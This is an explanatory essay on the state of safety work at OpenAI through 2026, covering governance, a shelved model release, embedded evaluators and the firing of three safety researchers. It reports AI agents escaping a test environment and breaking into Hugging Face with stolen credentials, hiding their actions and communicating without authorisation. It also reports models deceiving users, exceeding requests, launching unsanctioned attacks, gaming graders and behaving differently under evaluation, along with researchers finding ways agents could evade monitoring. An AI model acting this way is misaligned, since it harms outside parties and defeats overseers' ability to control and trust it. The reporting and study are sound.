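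The closures come closer to showing that safety work had become impossible, but only for some kinds of work. After October 2024, Campbell could not find a job at OpenAI where she could continue hers. Publication limits had a similar effect on Brundage, whose research needed an outside audience. People who tested models or trained them to behave well still had jobs and, after July 2026, possibly more influence over how OpenAI built its models. But they had no leader outside the research hierarchy who could object on their behalf, so they risked being overruled.

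Robinson's argument is the broadest. He claims that competent safety work cannot make up for a method of development that counts on things going wrong. He does not argue that the work itself could not be done, since he and his colleagues did it and produced the 12 reports. Nor did he say that changing the method from inside was impossible. "Perhaps I should have stayed and fought", he wrote, but he said he and his colleagues had been too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes, let alone make them.

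## The case that safety work at OpenAI was still possible

OpenAI's position, as Chen put it in a July 2026 memo, is that safety belongs inside the research and release process, so outsiders should judge the company's safety work by how it builds and releases its models. On this view, even if every criticism of the team closures is right, it still matters whether anyone at OpenAI can stop a dangerous model. By late 2026 the company could point to a board committee with power over releases, a model it had cancelled after safety tests, and agreements to let outside researchers check its work.

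### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month it dissolved the Superalignment team. Goldman reported that the committee's original job was only to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions. By September 2026 it had final authority over new model releases, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair is Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who later testified in the Musk trial and who researches AI security.

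In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He has warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control in the near future. Jordan News also reports that he thinks the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path that makes this risk acceptably small. If OpenAI had wanted the appointment only to reassure people, it could have chosen someone less critical.

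However, OpenAI had to appoint someone. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website critical of the company, an agreement with California's attorney general gave the Foundation a year to add a director who was not on the company's board. Christiano's appointment met that condition about six weeks before the deadline. Of the Foundation's 11 directors, only he and Kolter have no seat on the company's board, though Christiano attends its meetings as a non-voting observer. Both are on the committee, so that committee is probably more independent of the company than the full Foundation board.

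The committee may still have less power in practice than it has formally. In November 2023 the board had an undisputed right to dismiss Altman, but three of the four directors who used it lost their seats within days. A committee that blocked a release that management, investors and most of the staff wanted could face similar pressure.

A veto over releases also can't prevent harm from a model that nobody has yet proposed to release. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) adds that OpenAI's agents hacked other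 companies that summer, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done. The Foundation describes the committee as governing safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, which would include the security of test environments, but this broad remit did not prevent the break-in.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of Safety Systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

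The cancellation of Astra 6.1 is the best evidence for OpenAI's position, because it was expensive. It came the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, questions the theory that OpenAI was trying to make its technology sound impressively dangerous, because he thinks the company must have noticed that investors were already reacting badly to safety worries. The cancellation also came only two months after OpenAI put Safety Systems under its research leadership. Critics of that change had feared that safety staff would be unable to stop a launch, but here a poor result on alignment tests was enough to stop one. The evidence would be stronger if executives had wanted to go ahead and Jain had overruled them, but nothing OpenAI said suggests that they disagreed.

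OpenAI cancelled a product but kept its base model, planning to build later versions of GPT-6 on it while working on the faults. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. This is a reasonable way to fix a model if the fixes remove the deception and don't just make it harder to detect. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe whether a model was inside the company or in users' hands. Cancelling a launch protects users, but employees and their agents may still work with the model.

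Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that OpenAI was the one to make it. A company that loses customers by waiting has a reason to lower its standard next time, and its competitors may not wait at all. He also points out that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, had troubling test results too. The UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

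### Outside assessors

OpenAI says independent groups have tested early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they tested for deception, the ability to undermine human oversight, laboratory planning and hacking, among other things. Apollo Research, a nonprofit when Balesni helped to found it, studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that outsiders who see only a nearly finished model learn little about the company's monitoring and procedures, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. It proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

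Altman promised something close to that on 12 September 2026, when he said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. One was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The agreements came on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

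Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safeguards. They will check whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within the access it has. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks studying whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this seemed a lot like contract work.

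METR's and Apollo's assignments cover stages of development that pre-release tests miss. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain publicly how any cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. None of the assessors can halt a training run or a launch, but Transluce can at least give its evidence to people who have power over launches.

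The public will see less, because Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Hugging Face incident is a good reason to want those results. OpenAI also approves the embedded staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This rule could discourage the employees assessors most need to hear from. OpenAI replied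 that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as a voluntary step by OpenAI, but judged that it did not meet Altman's promise.

An earlier exercise better shows what such access can achieve. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the work began. OpenAI has since written in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers could not force OpenAI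 to make this change, and OpenAI may already have been planning it, but the change closed a serious gap they had documented.

### The argument for staying

Many safety researchers have a different reason for working at OpenAI, which doesn't require much trust in its leaders. They think people inside the company see dangers before anyone else and can act on them in time. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni made this argument in October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies, calls researchers inside OpenAI "a frontline defense against things going wrong".

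All three had good alternatives. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo. They joined OpenAI, or rejoined in Wang's case, after the departures Kokotajlo described, so they presumably knew about the complaints.

Much of their work concerned monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. If a model writes out a plan to deceive its user, a person or another AI system can catch it. The method fails if the reasoning becomes unreadable or stops reflecting what the model does. Korbak investigated why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra models, which is hard to determine without knowing how the company trained them. Balesni worked on alignment evaluations, the kind of test on which GPT-6.1 Astra did badly, and on an agreement between companies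 not to develop models that people cannot monitor. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to train or use.

Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety can catch up. After the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed a petition for pacing. So many public signatures are hard to reconcile with a workforce too frightened to speak, at least in July 2026.

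OpenAI's safety staff could also publish unwelcome results. Apollo lists joint research showing that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen. Another joint project found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly act on their predictions of what a grader will reward rather than on users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. That finding was embarrassing for OpenAI, so its publication shows that the communications department did not block everything embarrassing. Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing may still have been right in 2024, and Brundage's policy research may have faced stricter limits than technical work.

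The argument for staying is weakest where it assumes that researchers who see a danger can prevent it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that monitorability was still getting worse despite their work, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had publicly said the same. Korbak and colleagues were also at OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two of them helped investigate, which is valuable, but the harm had already happened. Researchers who stay may be making things less bad, but that is hard to measure from outside.

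### The view that the departures hardly mattered

In 2024, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought AGI was decades away, and they disagreed with both OpenAI's critics and its safety researchers. Goldman reports that they regarded climate change and future pandemics as the real existential risks and thought AI could help address them. They worried that a fixation on AGI would lead to laws that stifled innovation.

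If they had been right about the timing, OpenAI could have rebuilt its AGI safety staff several times over before needing it. Forecasters in late 2026 expect much less time. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Sentinel, another group, expects superhuman AI around 2028.

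### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. They published their letter on 8 October. The next day, the company said it had acted after "a thorough investigation", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

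Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI accused the three fired safety team members of a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons. The following comparison sets their letter and posts beside OpenAI's replies.

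| Point in dispute | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | OpenAI told him, only verbally, that this was the reason; talking to METR was his job | Did not link the dismissals to METR |
| Balesni's contact with outside groups | He removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and never shared intellectual property | Gave no details |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes and had already asked IT to remove the access | Gave no details |
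| A leak to The Information about less monitorable models | They were not the source, and the article damaged their own work | Gave no details |
| The rules | The company was still writing its policies during the investigation | The policies were clear, and all three broke them more than once |
| The motive | The stated reasons were a pretext | "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" |
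| Work with outside assessors | OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to end it | It would continue |

The researchers do not deny all the conduct. Wang opened the email, and Balesni shared materials outside the company. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether they had permission and whether the rules were clear. OpenAI could settle part of it by publishing the policies that applied in August and September. Legal or privacy reasons may keep it from discussing individuals, but they would not prevent it from publishing a policy.

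OpenAI's answers about METR are also hard to reconcile. It did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune, but NPR paraphrased it as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests such work was at least part of the case. Korbak's account is consistent with this, but he and his colleagues have an obvious interest in the most innocent explanation. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the evidence from its investigation.

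Korbak and colleagues wrote in the letter that until the week OpenAI fired them, employees "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company encouraged employees to consult independent safety organisations. Those dismissed had a serious grievance against OpenAI and little reason to flatter it, so their testimony is good evidence that at least some safety researchers could work properly there well after Kokotajlo, Brundage and Campbell had left.

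They also wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. They could know this only from people still at OpenAI, and it is too early to measure the effect. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's allegations were true. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the cautious response is to have fewer of them. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, including one that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

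The researchers' worst fear about METR did not come true, because OpenAI signed a new agreement with it in November. Korbak was unimpressed by the wider programme and called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". The agreements make some of the rules clearer, as he and his colleagues had asked. But Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with unapproved employees, which restricts the informal contact that Korbak and his colleagues had considered essential to their work.
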